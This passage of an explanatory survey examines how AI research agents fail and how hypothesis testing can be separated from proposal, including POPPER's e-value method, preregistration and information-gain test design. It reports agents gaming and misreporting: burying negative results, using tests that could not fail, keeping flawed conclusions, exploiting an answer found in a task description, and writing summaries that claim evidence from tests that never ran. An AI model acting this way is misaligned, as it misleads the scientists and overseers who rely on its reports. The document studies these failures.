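Those two systems ran on models that are now old. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks and gave each to eight combinations of model and software, making 800 runs. A judging agent then read the code, logs and reports. The faults it found included these:

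| Fault | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Finding a serious flaw in the work and reporting the conclusion unrevised | 82.5% |
| Claiming too much while burying negative results | 78.1% |
| Validating the result in a way that could not fail, or relying on a similar shortcut | 69.0% |
| Presenting an experiment as a test of a hypothesis it didn't test | 52.5% |
| Setting a condition for disproof that was out of reach | 44.6% |

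The judging agent agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't give its accuracy for each fault. They also treat the category that includes the first row as less certain than the others. They don't compare the research agents with human researchers, who commit some of these faults too.

In one run, an agent tested whether a simple model could forecast the load on a building's heating and cooling system better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model beat the network by 22.4%, but the network had barely learned anything, explaining less than 8% of the variation. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. It still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure instead of retraining the network, which would have taken a one-line fix. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, describe a similar case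 in which their system went on to test a hypothesis against a baseline that performed 95% below established benchmarks.

Ding and colleagues see a general pattern in the research they surveyed, in which agents check that an experiment ran and that a number changed but rarely check that the comparison was fair. An agent may change the method, the dataset and a setting at once, then credit the improvement to its method. The trivial VAV1 test has the same fault. Ding and colleagues base this pattern on their reading of the literature and don't measure how often it occurs.

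Fei and colleagues trace most of the faults to agents not going back to question whether their chosen path was sound. An agent may accept its initial framing and never consider a second hypothesis, which leaves no alternative in the record for a reviewer to compare. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that agents don't reliably consider what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong.

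Some agents also keep an answer after the evidence for it is removed. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence* (2026), researchers removed the evidence behind the correct answers to a set of data-analysis questions. Claude agents noticed that the evidence was missing, yet their answers still earned 77% of the credit under the original answer key. A better test helps little if the agent's conclusion doesn't depend on the result.

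### Strategy or carelessness

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes analysts who lack the skill to find the truth from those led away from it by other pressures. One way to tell them apart is to change only how favourable a result looks and see whether the agent's choice changes. By this standard, agents do choose strategically. The best evidence comes from choices made after seeing results, as in the reruns by Gunsilius and colleagues and the reversed scores in Luo and colleagues' audit. Choices made before seeing results look more careless, as when Agent Laboratory took whatever came first on the list.

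There are exceptions, especially when an agent has an explicit score to maximise. On one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, the agent was supposed to learn from data how to solve a kind of equation. It found the exact solution in the task description and submitted it without reading the training data.

Carelessness probably explains more of the bad tests in these studies than strategy does. The most common faults in Fei and colleagues' runs appeared at similar rates across all eight combinations, mostly on tasks with no score to maximize. The explanation is tentative because counting tests that could not fail doesn't show why the agent chose them. None of these experiments trained an agent with a reward for hypotheses that pass, and strategy could explain a much larger share of the bad tests in an agent trained that way.

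A separate test designer should largely prevent selection after the fact, provided it fixes the analysis and the rule for the verdict before anyone sees the results. The case for a separate designer is weaker when the problem is carelessness, because a second copy of the same model may well build the same broken baseline. Also, in most of Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent had already found a serious flaw, but nothing in the system could stop the report. Fei and colleagues suggest that the software could block a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, though they haven't tested this. The principal investigator in the diamond laboratory rejected a flawed run even though it favoured its own law. The power to reject a bad experiment may do more to prevent careless errors than having a separate agent design it.

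## Fixing the hypothesis before the test, with controlled error rates

In the mildest form of separation, a developer fixes the hypothesis, has another agent design the tests, and uses a statistical rule chosen beforehand to decide the outcome. The proposer then can't change the hypothesis or the standard of proof once results come in. Human scientists do something similar when they preregister a study.

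### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers file their hypothesis, the data they will collect and the analysis they will run before they see any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments with AI agents invite three habits that raised false-positive rates in research on people. These are optional stopping (checking the result as data come in and stopping when it looks good), outcome switching (reporting a different measure from the planned one because it worked better) and selective reporting (leaving out the analyses that failed). Researchers can still do all three after filing a plan, but readers can compare the plan with the finished paper.

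In the simulated employment trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents that could choose their analysis after seeing the data produced false positives at least ten times as often as a fixed analysis would have.

But preregistration doesn't stop anyone from planning a bad test. A researcher could register the trivial VAV1 experiment and follow the plan exactly, and the hypothesis would still almost always pass, whether or not it was true. Running a simulation before collecting data might expose the flaw.

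An agent can also cheat easily when the data already exist, by trying hundreds of analyses and then registering the best one. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) froze its plan and every script, and printed the plan's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Its analysis stops if a script no longer matches its own hash. But only a private repository records the time of the freeze, so readers can use the hash to check which plan was frozen, but not when it was written.

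*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a way around this for studies in which a language model produces or labels the data. Researchers commit to a procedure, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they could not have tried in advance. This reduced p-hacking, the search for an analysis that gives the wanted result, but at least one hack still worked on four of the six models released later.

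### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

POPPER, the automated tester that Huang and colleagues built, combines a fixed hypothesis with a rule for adding up evidence. Its name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. A person or another model supplies a hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of IL-2", and POPPER can't alter it. The *null hypothesis* is the dull alternative that ZAP70 has no such effect. POPPER then works in rounds:

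1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a way to test it. It sees the layout of each data table, with a sample row, and the p-values from earlier rounds, but not the rest of the data.
2. The design agent criticises its own proposal. It asks whether the predicted pattern would be absent if the null hypothesis were true, whether the test repeats an earlier one, and whether the available data can answer it.
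3. A relevance checker, which is a separate prompt to a language model, scores the test from 0.1 to 1. In the published logs, tests scoring 0.8 went ahead and tests scoring 0.6 did not.
4. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis in Python and returns a p-value.
5. A formula turns the p-value into an e-value, and POPPER multiplies it into a running total.
6. If the total reaches a threshold, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit of three or five tests.

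### From p-values to e-values

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls below 0.1 at most 10% of the time. An agent that ran up to five independent tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.1 would reject a true null hypothesis up to 41% of the time. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that combining p-values in sequence usually requires specialised corrections, whereas independent e-values can be combined by multiplying them.

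As in the drug-trial contracts, an e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against that hypothesis. POPPER's running total is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets all of it against the null hypothesis in each round. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler ends up with at most $1 on average, however they choose bets and decide when to quit. The chance of reaching $10 before quitting is then at most one in ten.

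POPPER uses this formula to convert each p-value, where κ is a number between 0 and 1:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

When p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as it is for an exact test of a true null hypothesis, e averages exactly 1. The running total has to reach 1/α, where α is the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the threshold is 10.

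The published examples are consistent with κ = 0.5, which makes the formula e = 0.5/√p. A p-value below 0.25 then raises the total and a higher one lowers it, but even p = 1 only halves it. Because of this flexibility, a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to validate a hypothesis by itself, even though the user allowed a false-positive rate of 10%.

The guarantee that a false hypothesis passes at most 10% of the time rests on three assumptions:

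- *Implication.* If the main null hypothesis is true, then the null hypothesis of every individual test is true too. If ZAP70 has nothing to do with IL-2, the pattern that each test looks for must be absent.
- *Valid evidence in every round.* Given all the data used so far, each new e-value still averages at most 1 under its own null hypothesis. The agents' training must also be independent of the data. Jin (2025), in *POPPER*, slides from a talk by one of the system's designers, adds that rounds should not reuse data.
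- *Stopping without foresight.* The decision to stop depends only on results already in.

When these conditions hold, each round multiplies a false hypothesis's total by a factor that averages at most 1, so extra rounds don't raise its expected total. In the final version of their paper, Huang and colleagues stress that an arbitrary language model won't naturally meet the conditions, and that much of their work went into meeting them approximately.

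### The ZAP70 example and the cost of a failed test

POPPER's run on ZAP70 took four rounds. The paper gives the p-values and most of the totals, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Round | Pattern the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ZAP70's activity goes along with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
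| 3 | Variants that change ZAP70's activity also change IL-2 pathway activity in immune cells | none | 0.5 (inferred) | 1.33 (inferred) |
| 4 | Rare ZAP70 variants go along with immune traits related to IL-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test failed to produce a result. According to the main text, POPPER records such a test as a failed attempt and moves on, and the published algorithm includes only completed tests in the total. The total for ZAP70 should then have been about 61. The reported total is half that, so the failed test seems to have been counted as a factor of 0.5.

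A log for another gene, LCP2, suggests how this happens. In the first round the execution agent looked at a shortened list of genes, wrongly concluded that LCP2 and IL-2 were missing from the data, and returned a p-value of 1.0 as the "default when test cannot be performed". POPPER treated this like any other result and halved the total. (In round four, the agent found 54 entries for LCP2 in the same table.)

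Giving failed tests a default p-value of 1 is safer than skipping them. A p-value of 1 yields 0.5, the lowest value the formula can give, so the default never helps a false hypothesis. Skipping failed tests is safe only if the failure has nothing to do with what the result would have been, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the final version. If an agent tended to give up on tests that were going badly, skipping them would hide the bad results. The safer policy reduces power somewhat, though it didn't change the verdict on ZAP70 or LCP2, both of which passed.

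### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three benchmarks. Two contained hypotheses about whether genes regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, with 22 biological tables of about 85 million rows as data. The third had 86 published findings from six fields, including sociology and economics. To get false hypotheses, they shuffled the data columns. False-positive rates were between 8% and 10% on all three benchmarks, and power was between 58% and 64%.

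They also removed or replaced parts of the system. On the IL-2 benchmark this gave:

| Version | False-positive rate | Power | Power ÷ false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.2% | 58% | 7.1 |
| No relevance checker | 34% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values, instead of e-values | 26% | 80% | 3.0 |
| The model estimates the strength of evidence itself | 1.6% | 18.5% | 11.6 |
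| Code written directly, without step-by-step reasoning | 10.5% | 53% | 5.0 |
| POPPER with OpenAI's o1 | 3.1% | 34% | 10.8 |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78% | 84% | 1.1 |

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the value in the last column. Removing the relevance checker raised power, but it raised false positives much more, so a pass was weaker evidence. The version that lets the model estimate the evidence itself does well here, but it had a false-positive rate of 18% on the interferon-gamma benchmark.

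The most worrying result is in the last row, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had a false positive rate of 78% under the same formula and threshold, which are supposed to limit it to 10%. A pass from that version was almost no evidence for a hypothesis. The guarantee holds only if the model designs relevant tests and computes valid p-values. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but a developer would have to measure the rate for each new model.

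Huang and colleagues also recruited nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who between them tested 18 of the IL-2 hypotheses, nine true and nine false. POPPER ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests as these experts and was 9.7 times as fast, which is decent evidence that it saves time. The evidence that it matches experts is weak. According to Jin's slides, both had a power of 67%, or six of the nine true hypotheses, but with only nine, that score is compatible with a true power anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The participants also had to work from the supplied tables alone, and two of them described themselves as beginners in analysing genetic data.

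The team had o1 sort 128 failed runs by type of failure, then checked 30 of its labels by hand and agreed with 93% of them. The most common problem, in 36% of the failed runs, was misreading a p-value or its context. In 28% the agent didn't find an effective test, and in 17% it used a test that violated the implication assumption. The team saw only one case of invented data or results and no p-hacking.

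POPPER can also misreport its own results after reaching a verdict. In the LCP2 run, the summary meant for a human scientist reported a strong correlation from the test that never ran, and significant physical interactions from a test that had found none. The statistical rule doesn't use the summary, so the verdict was unaffected, but someone who read only the summary would have thought both tests had found evidence.

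### A designer that looks for support

POPPER's design agent tries to refute the *null* hypothesis rather than the main hypothesis, despite the system's name, so a small p-value counts as evidence that ZAP70 does regulate IL-2. According to the agent's prompt, a good test "should serve as a strong evidence for the main hypothesis". If a test finds nothing, the total falls by half at most, and the agent can try again. If every try fails, POPPER leaves the hypothesis unvalidated, which is different from finding evidence that it is false.

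This is not a flaw in itself, since ordinary significance testing works the same way and a true hypothesis should produce supporting evidence. But it means that POPPER's protection comes from valid p-values and the implication assumption, not from a hostile test designer. A designer who wanted the hypothesis to pass could break that assumption without falsifying any numbers.

To do so, the designer needs a pattern that would exist even if the hypothesis were false. Suppose it tests whether VAV1 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. Many genes are more active there for reasons unrelated to IL-2. The p-value could be tiny and valid, and the hypothesis would pass whether or not VAV1 raises IL-2. This is another form of the trivial test, and the e-value formula can't detect it.

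POPPER's design agent has proposed almost exactly this test, with no reward for doing so. For the gene RAB39A, it considered checking for higher activity in immune tissue but rejected the idea because a gene could be active there for other reasons. For LCP2, it accepted the same idea, reasoning that a gene that doesn't regulate IL-2 wouldn't *need* to be active in immune tissue. This reasoning fails because such a gene could still be active there. The relevance checker noted this possibility in its explanation but still scored the test 0.8. The test returned a p-value of 0.00008, which raised the total from 0.41 to 22.68, and POPPER validated the hypothesis. The verdict was right according to the benchmark, which lists LCP2 as a regulator of IL-2, but the decisive test was a poor reason for reaching it.

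The checker's instructions help to explain the mistake. It is told to assess how relevant the test is, how strong the evidence would be and whether there is a plausible mechanism, but not whether the pattern could appear if the main hypothesis were false. Only the design agent has to consider that, and only for its own proposals. Three of the researchers rated a sample of tests with the checker's rubric and called 77% of them strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.55). If developers trained the designer to get hypotheses through, the checker would be its main obstacle, and it seems too lenient for that role.

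The benchmarks probably understate this problem. Shuffling the columns removes any link between a gene and IL-2, but it also removes the gene's tendency to be active in immune tissue. A test like the one for LCP2 would rarely produce a false positive on shuffled data, but it could often produce one on real data for a gene that has nothing to do with IL-2. A harder benchmark would use real data on genes that are active in immune cells but had no effect on IL-2 in the CRISPR screens. The 8% false-positive rate measures how often POPPER finds a pattern in noise. Until someone runs the harder benchmark, the rate for plausible but false hypotheses is unknown and could be much higher.

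Shuffling the data doesn't remove every irrelevant pattern either. After rejecting the immune-tissue idea for RAB39A, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near that gene affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead checked whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a different kind of white blood cell. This irrelevant test gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹³, which raised the combined e-value from about 1 to about a million. Because e-values are multiplied, one very large value from a bad test can outweigh all the other results.

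### Reused data and things the model already knows

Reusing data can also break the guarantee. In the run for another gene, GRAP2, all four tests used the same table of gene activity across tissues, and three of them tested in slightly different ways whether GRAP2's activity correlated with IL-2's. The first test gave a p-value of 0.031, which converts to an e-value of only 2.84. The combined e-value was 9.91 after three rounds, just short of the threshold, and 20.94 after the fourth. If the correlation had arisen by chance, it would have appeared in each of those three tests, but POPPER multiplied the e-values as if every round had brought new evidence.

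How much this matters depends on the number of rounds. In the extreme case, where a designer repeats exactly the same test, a false hypothesis passes just under 10% of the time with five repeats. The rate is this low because the conversion from p-values discards so much evidence. With ten repeats, it rises to 16%. A designer that picks its variations cleverly could produce a higher rate than exact repetition does, even within five rounds, and the relevance checker does not check for overlap.

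Hiding the values from the design agent does not help if the model learned the answer in training from papers that used the same public data. Huang and colleagues warn that in the most extreme case this would lead to severe p-hacking, and they recommend using data unlikely to have been in the training set. This recommendation is hard to follow with the well-known databases that make POPPER useful in biology.

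### Controlling errors across many hypotheses

Even with a 10% limit on false positives, most validated hypotheses can be false if few of those submitted are true. At POPPER's measured rates on the IL-2 benchmark, if only one in ten submitted hypotheses were true, 56% of the validated ones would be false. Discovery agents can generate thousands of hypotheses, so users may care more about the *false discovery rate*, the average share of validated hypotheses that are false.

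Huang and colleagues point out that e-values suit eBH, an existing method for controlling the false discovery rate. To accept k of m hypotheses, eBH requires each of the k to have an e-value of at least m/(kα), where α is the target rate. With 20 hypotheses and α at 0.1, accepting ten would require e-values of at least 20, while accepting three would require at least 67. POPPER stops testing a hypothesis once its combined e-value reaches 10, so it would often have to run longer to meet this standard. Huang and colleagues haven't tested that version.

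Later work uses parts of this approach. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) controls the false discovery rate across many findings about how an AI model behaves, whereas POPPER combines several tests of one hypothesis. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to the verifiers that check an agent's work. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) treats each decision an agent makes as a hypothesis and uses e-values to assess, while the agent is still running, how often it is right.

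The running total could also set the proposer's pay. Chugg and colleagues study contracts that pay the agent at the end of a study. They prove that such a contract removes the expected profit from false hypotheses, no matter when the agent chooses to stop, if and only if the payment divided by the entry fee is an e-value at every possible stopping point. POPPER's total has this property if its assumptions hold. If the implication assumption fails, the proposer would be paid for irrelevant patterns, and the payments could be large because the total has no upper limit.

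### Old data and new experiments

Fa and Culjak welcome POPPER as proof that agents can scrutinise claims as well as promote them, but object that its "experiments" are all reanalyses of existing data. They cite the RAB39A error, in which an agent found regulatory evidence where there was none. The framework could in principle direct laboratory work, and Huang and colleagues suggest that fresh data would make its assumptions easier to meet, because nobody could have seen the data in advance. When Jin presented the system in April 2025, laboratory data collection was still marked as a "dream".

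The objection seems right, and better statistics wouldn't answer it. GRAP2's activity could correlate with IL-2's because GRAP2 raises IL-2, or only because T cells use both genes. The correlation would appear either way, so measuring it more precisely, at any error rate, can't show which explanation is correct. Switching GRAP2 on in stimulated T cells could show this, because IL-2 should rise only if the first explanation is correct.

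## Choosing tests on which rival hypotheses disagree

A developer could also reward a test designer for telling apart rival explanations, such as the two explanations of GRAP2's correlation with IL-2. The reward would not depend on which explanation is right, and the designer would get no reward for a test that every hypothesis passes or every hypothesis fails.

### Strong inference

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how a scientist with only one explanation grows attached to it, as a parent does to a child. The scientist looks for facts that fit, neglects facts that don't, and starts forcing the facts to fit the theory. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation at once, so that the scientist doesn't become too attached to any one of them.

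In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) combined this idea with decisive tests. A scientist should list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. For example, biologists wanted to know whether the two strands of DNA stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled the strands with a heavier isotope and showed that they separate. Platt also recommended asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove. The trivial VAV1 test couldn't disprove any hypothesis about VAV1.

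Platt believed this method explained why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other fields. The evidence is weak, since it consists mostly of examples from successful laboratories, and Platt conceded that every field has crucial experiments.

The method also works best when only one of the hypotheses can be true. Chamberlin thought that old river valleys, glaciers and sagging of the earth's crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, so the task was to estimate how much each had contributed. Similarly, GRAP2 might both raise IL-2 and be a gene that T cells use anyway. Switching it on would show whether it has an effect, but not how much of the correlation the effect explains.

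Discovery agents need rival hypotheses even if they aren't attached to their own. Fei and colleagues found that an agent may never consider a second hypothesis, in which case a test designer has no rivals to test against each other.

### Expected information gain

Few experiments rule out a hypothesis completely. Most shift the odds, so a designer needs a way to measure how much a result is likely to shift them. The usual measure starts from *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty in a belief. For a hypothesis with probability p it is

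H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the hypothesis is certainly true or certainly false. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

expected information gain = H(belief now) − average over possible results of H(belief after the result)

Suppose a designer gives even odds that GRAP2 affects IL-2, an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose also that switching the gene on is followed by a rise in IL-2 80% of the time if GRAP2 has an effect and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

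- A rise has a probability of 42.5%. It would lift belief to 94% and leave 0.32 bits of uncertainty.
- No rise has a probability of 57.5%. It would lower belief to 17% and leave 0.67 bits.

On average, 0.52 bits of uncertainty remain after the experiment, so its expected gain is 0.48 bits. Measuring the correlation again has an expected gain of zero. If the designer had already been 95% sure of the effect, switching the gene on would have had an expected gain of only 0.09 bits.

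The same calculation for the prosecutor's tests, with a prior of 0.3, shows how this reward differs from paying for passes or failures:

| Test | Hypotheses that pass | Hypotheses that fail | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Fair | 30.5% | 69.5% | 0.55 |
| Perfect | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| Impossible to pass | 1% | 99% | 0 |

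A designer rewarded for passes would choose the trivial test, and one rewarded for failures would choose the impossible test. A designer rewarded for information would choose the perfect test if it were available and the fair test otherwise.

Expected information gain is also the improvement a forecaster expects in its logarithmic score from seeing the result, so it encourages the same kind of choice as a proper score for forecasting the truth. It can be calculated without knowing the truth, and needing to know the truth was the main obstacle to scoring forecasts in a working laboratory. However, the calculation relies on estimates of how likely each result is under each hypothesis, so an agent that reasoned as POPPER's did about LCP2 and immune tissue would calculate a high information gain for a nearly worthless test.

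A proposer could also make a weak test look informative by choosing an absurd rival. If the only alternative to "VAV1 raises IL-2" were "stimulated T cells never make IL-2", even the trivial test would separate them well. Giving the absurd rival a realistic probability reduces the problem, since testing for a rival with a 1% chance of being true yields at most 0.08 bits of expected information. But a proposer that sets the probabilities can give the absurd rival more weight. Someone else should therefore supply at least some of the rivals and set their probabilities.

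### Evolving models and tests together

Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, turned the search for disagreement into an algorithm. Their *estimation-exploration algorithm* keeps one population of candidate models of some hidden system and another population of candidate tests. It works like this:

1. Run a random test on the real system and record the result.
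2. Evolve the models by repeatedly copying the better ones with small random changes. A model scores well if it reproduces every result so far.
3. Evolve the tests in the same way. A test scores well if the best models make different predictions about it, as measured by the variance of those predictions.
4. Run only the best test on the real system, add its result to the record, and return to step 2.

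The algorithm can try thousands of tests on the models while running only one real experiment. When the predictions are yes or no, their variance is zero if all the models agree and highest if the models split evenly, in which case the result will count against about half of them.

In one set of experiments, the task was to work out the rules of a simple hidden machine with ten internal states that accepted or rejected strings of ten 0s and 1s. Bongard and Lipson split the models into two separate groups of 100, so that they would not all become alike, and looked for strings on which the best model from each group disagreed. They compared this method with the same algorithm using random strings as tests, and with a standard evolutionary search that had the answers to all 1,024 possible strings from the start. They ran each method 40 times on each of 30 machines.

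For most of the machines, the algorithm needed significantly fewer tests than random testing to find a perfect model. In one run it succeeded after about 190 tests, while the other two methods never succeeded. It also usually needed less searching than the method with all 1,024 answers, although it used only about a fifth as much data. Random testing always did worse than the method with all the answers, so the algorithm's advantage came from its choice of tests and not merely from alternating between models and tests. The algorithm was also better at finding rare results, such as the few strings accepted by a machine that rejected nearly everything.

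This is good evidence that disagreement is a useful guide for choosing tests, but the setting was easy. The machines were simulated, they always gave the same answer to the same string, and the algorithm knew how many states they had. The correct model was always one it could reach.

The real system also keeps the two populations from drifting away from the truth together. Every model has to explain every past result, and any peculiarity that only some models share makes them disagree, so it becomes a target for the next test. In later experiments, however, tests sometimes became too hard for any model to explain, and Bongard and Lipson had to add safeguards.

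Variance and information gain can also rank experiments differently when measurements are noisy. Suppose two hypotheses predict readings of 10 and 14 in one experiment, where the typical error is 1, and readings of 10 and 40 in another, where the typical error is 100. The predictions vary more in the second experiment, but its result would barely help distinguish the hypotheses. A score based only on the variance of the predictions would still favor the second experiment because it ignores the noise, which expected information gain takes into account.

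### Modules that bet against each other

Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) describes another scheme, from 1997–2002, in which two learning modules bet on the results of experiments. Either module can propose an experiment, which is a computer program to run. The proposer predicts what the program will do and stakes some reward on the prediction. The other module can accept the bet by making the opposite prediction, or decline it. If it accepts, the system runs the program and the loser gives the staked reward to the winner.

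Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, give an example of a question that the modules might bet on: when a program signals that it has finished, will storage cell number 15 contain the value 5? The possible payments are:

| Module A predicts | Module B predicts | Result | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | +1 | −1 |
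| Yes | No | No | −1 | +1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |

The two modules bet only when they disagree, so a question on which they agree brings neither any reward. Running a program also takes time that a module could have spent on a bet it was likely to win, so both have an incentive to avoid obvious questions. They also have an incentive to avoid questions that are far too difficult, since a module that is only guessing will win and lose equally often.

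The rewards in every row add up to zero, so the two modules can't raise their combined reward by rigging an experiment. They could only move reward from one to the other, and the module that stood to lose would decline the bet. This protection covers only the bets, but Schmidhuber's modules could also earn rewards for outside tasks, and sharing such a reward could give two modules a common interest again.

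Zero-sum bets don't guarantee that the modules will keep experimenting, either. A module might decline every bet because the other module would propose only those it expected to win. This doesn't seem to have happened in the original experiments, where Schmidhuber reports that the modules developed increasingly complex skills in several stages. Those experiments showed that rewards from such bets can help an agent collect external rewards faster, but they did not test scientific hypotheses.

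The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. Both modules predict "yes" when the true answer is "no", and neither is rewarded for proposing a test that would show this. If both had learned from the same papers that GRAP2 raises IL-2, for example, neither would gain any reward by proposing to switch the gene on. As the modules learn from their bets, they will agree about more questions, and the reward is the same whether they are both right or both wrong. The estimation-exploration algorithm has the same weakness, because the variance of the models' predictions is zero whenever they all agree.

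One way to reduce this problem is to reward surprise after the experiment instead of disagreement before it. In the later design by Herrmann and colleagues, one neural network generates experiments and another predicts their results. The first network's reward depends on how much the second changes its prediction after learning from the result, so the most rewarding experiments are those whose results the second network confidently predicted wrong.

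The agent that invents experiments has to be rewarded for what the predictor learns, not simply for the predictor's errors. A 1990 version rewarded errors, so an agent could get stuck watching television static, which is always unpredictable but contains nothing to learn. Even when the reward depends on learning, the agent has to come across an experiment that exposes a mistake in the predictor, and it gets little reward from experiments whose results the predictor got right.

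### When the truth is not among the candidates

Expected information gain, the variance of predictions and the bets all measure disagreement among hypotheses already proposed. If those hypotheses are all wrong, the test that best separates them may only identify the least wrong one.

Choosing experiments actively can make this worse. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) points out that a mistaken model then affects what scientists measure, as well as how they interpret the results. Suppose a scientist assumes that a drug's effect changes linearly with its dose. The most informative measurements are then at the lowest and highest doses, which determine the slope most precisely. If the effect actually peaks in the middle, the scientist may never take a measurement that could show it. Evenly spaced doses would be less efficient if the relationship were linear, but could reveal the curve.

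*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also warns that an experiment can look highly informative under the assumed model but reveal little when run. It treats the choice of experiment as a game against nature, in which nature picks the least helpful process within a set distance of the assumed model and the experimenter picks the design that does best in that worst case. Without a limit on the distance, nature could make every experiment useless. This seems to protect well against a slightly wrong model, but not against the right explanation being missing from the hypotheses.

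A simpler precaution is to run some tests on which the candidates *agree*. When the estimation-exploration algorithm has found a promising model, Bongard and Lipson recommend checking it on a test the system has never seen. If the prediction fails, the result goes into the record and the search continues. Such checks have an expected information gain of about zero according to the current candidates, so a designer rewarded only for separating the candidates would never propose one. A developer would have to set aside part of the experimental budget for them.

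A failed check shows that a hypothesis is missing but doesn't supply it. Bongard and Lipson's evolving models can produce new candidates, but only within the form a programmer chose in advance.

### Language models that supply the rivals

Language models can propose hypotheses in many more forms. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations that might describe an unknown system. A numerical program then fits each equation to the data, calculates how well the data support it, and chooses the next experiment by expected information gain. Claude sees how well each equation did and where its predictions were off, then proposes more. In one run, the right equation wasn't among the first candidates, but Claude proposed it after nine observations, and it became the best-supported candidate.

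This separates the proposer from the test designer quite cleanly, since the program that chooses the experiment doesn't favor any equation. On four sets of simulated scientific problems, the system made more accurate final predictions than the other methods Yuh and colleagues tried. One of these methods, LLM-AutoSciLab, picks experiments on which its candidates' predictions disagree, and it never recovered the exact equation on three of the four sets. But the two systems also fit and compare equations differently, so these results don't show which way of choosing experiments is better.

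Yuh and colleagues ran a narrower comparison that does isolate the choice of experiment. A new result can help decide which equation is right or estimate the numbers in an equation, such as a reaction's maximum speed. Their program chose experiments for the first purpose, the second, both, or at random. Choosing for both gave the lowest final error on the two sets of problems where they tried it. On one set, which involved force laws, the other methods' final error was nearly as low, so choosing well mainly reduced the number of experiments needed. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) reports a related result from a rule-discovery task. An agent that sought information only about its current situation and the numbers within its models eliminated many implausible rules, but still couldn't distinguish between two plausible ones after 32 trials.

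The Model Discovery Agent (Murphy, 2026) prompts its language model for new hypotheses only when the best current one predicts badly. This saves computing, but a wrong hypothesis that predicts well enough may never trigger a new prompt. In one chemistry problem, the true reaction rate kept rising with an ingredient's concentration. After 15 experiments, the agent had settled on an equation in which the rate levels off, and it missed the accuracy target. LLM-AutoSciLab met the target on that problem but did worse than Murphy's agent on two others shown alongside it.

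### Choosing experiments for human participants

Both of those systems worked on simulated problems. AutoCog (Jagadish and colleagues) and *auto-psych* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested theories of human judgment on new participants. The theories in *auto-psych* were about why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Most people think HTTHHHTH looks more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

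The system started with four theories adapted from the psychology literature, each written as a program that predicts people's choices. In each round, a design agent proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and the system ranked them by how much information they should give about which theory was right. It then built an online experiment, recruited 40 people and collected their answers in less than an hour. A critic agent looked for patterns in the answers that the best theory failed to reproduce, and a theorist agent used those failures to write new theories. The critic can therefore find errors that all the theories share, which a search for disagreement among them can't do.

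Prystawski and colleagues ran the process three times, with three rounds each time. Every run produced a theory that fitted the answers better than the original four, though only slightly in one run. Across all the data, the best new theory accounted for 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained, compared with about 70% for the best original theory.

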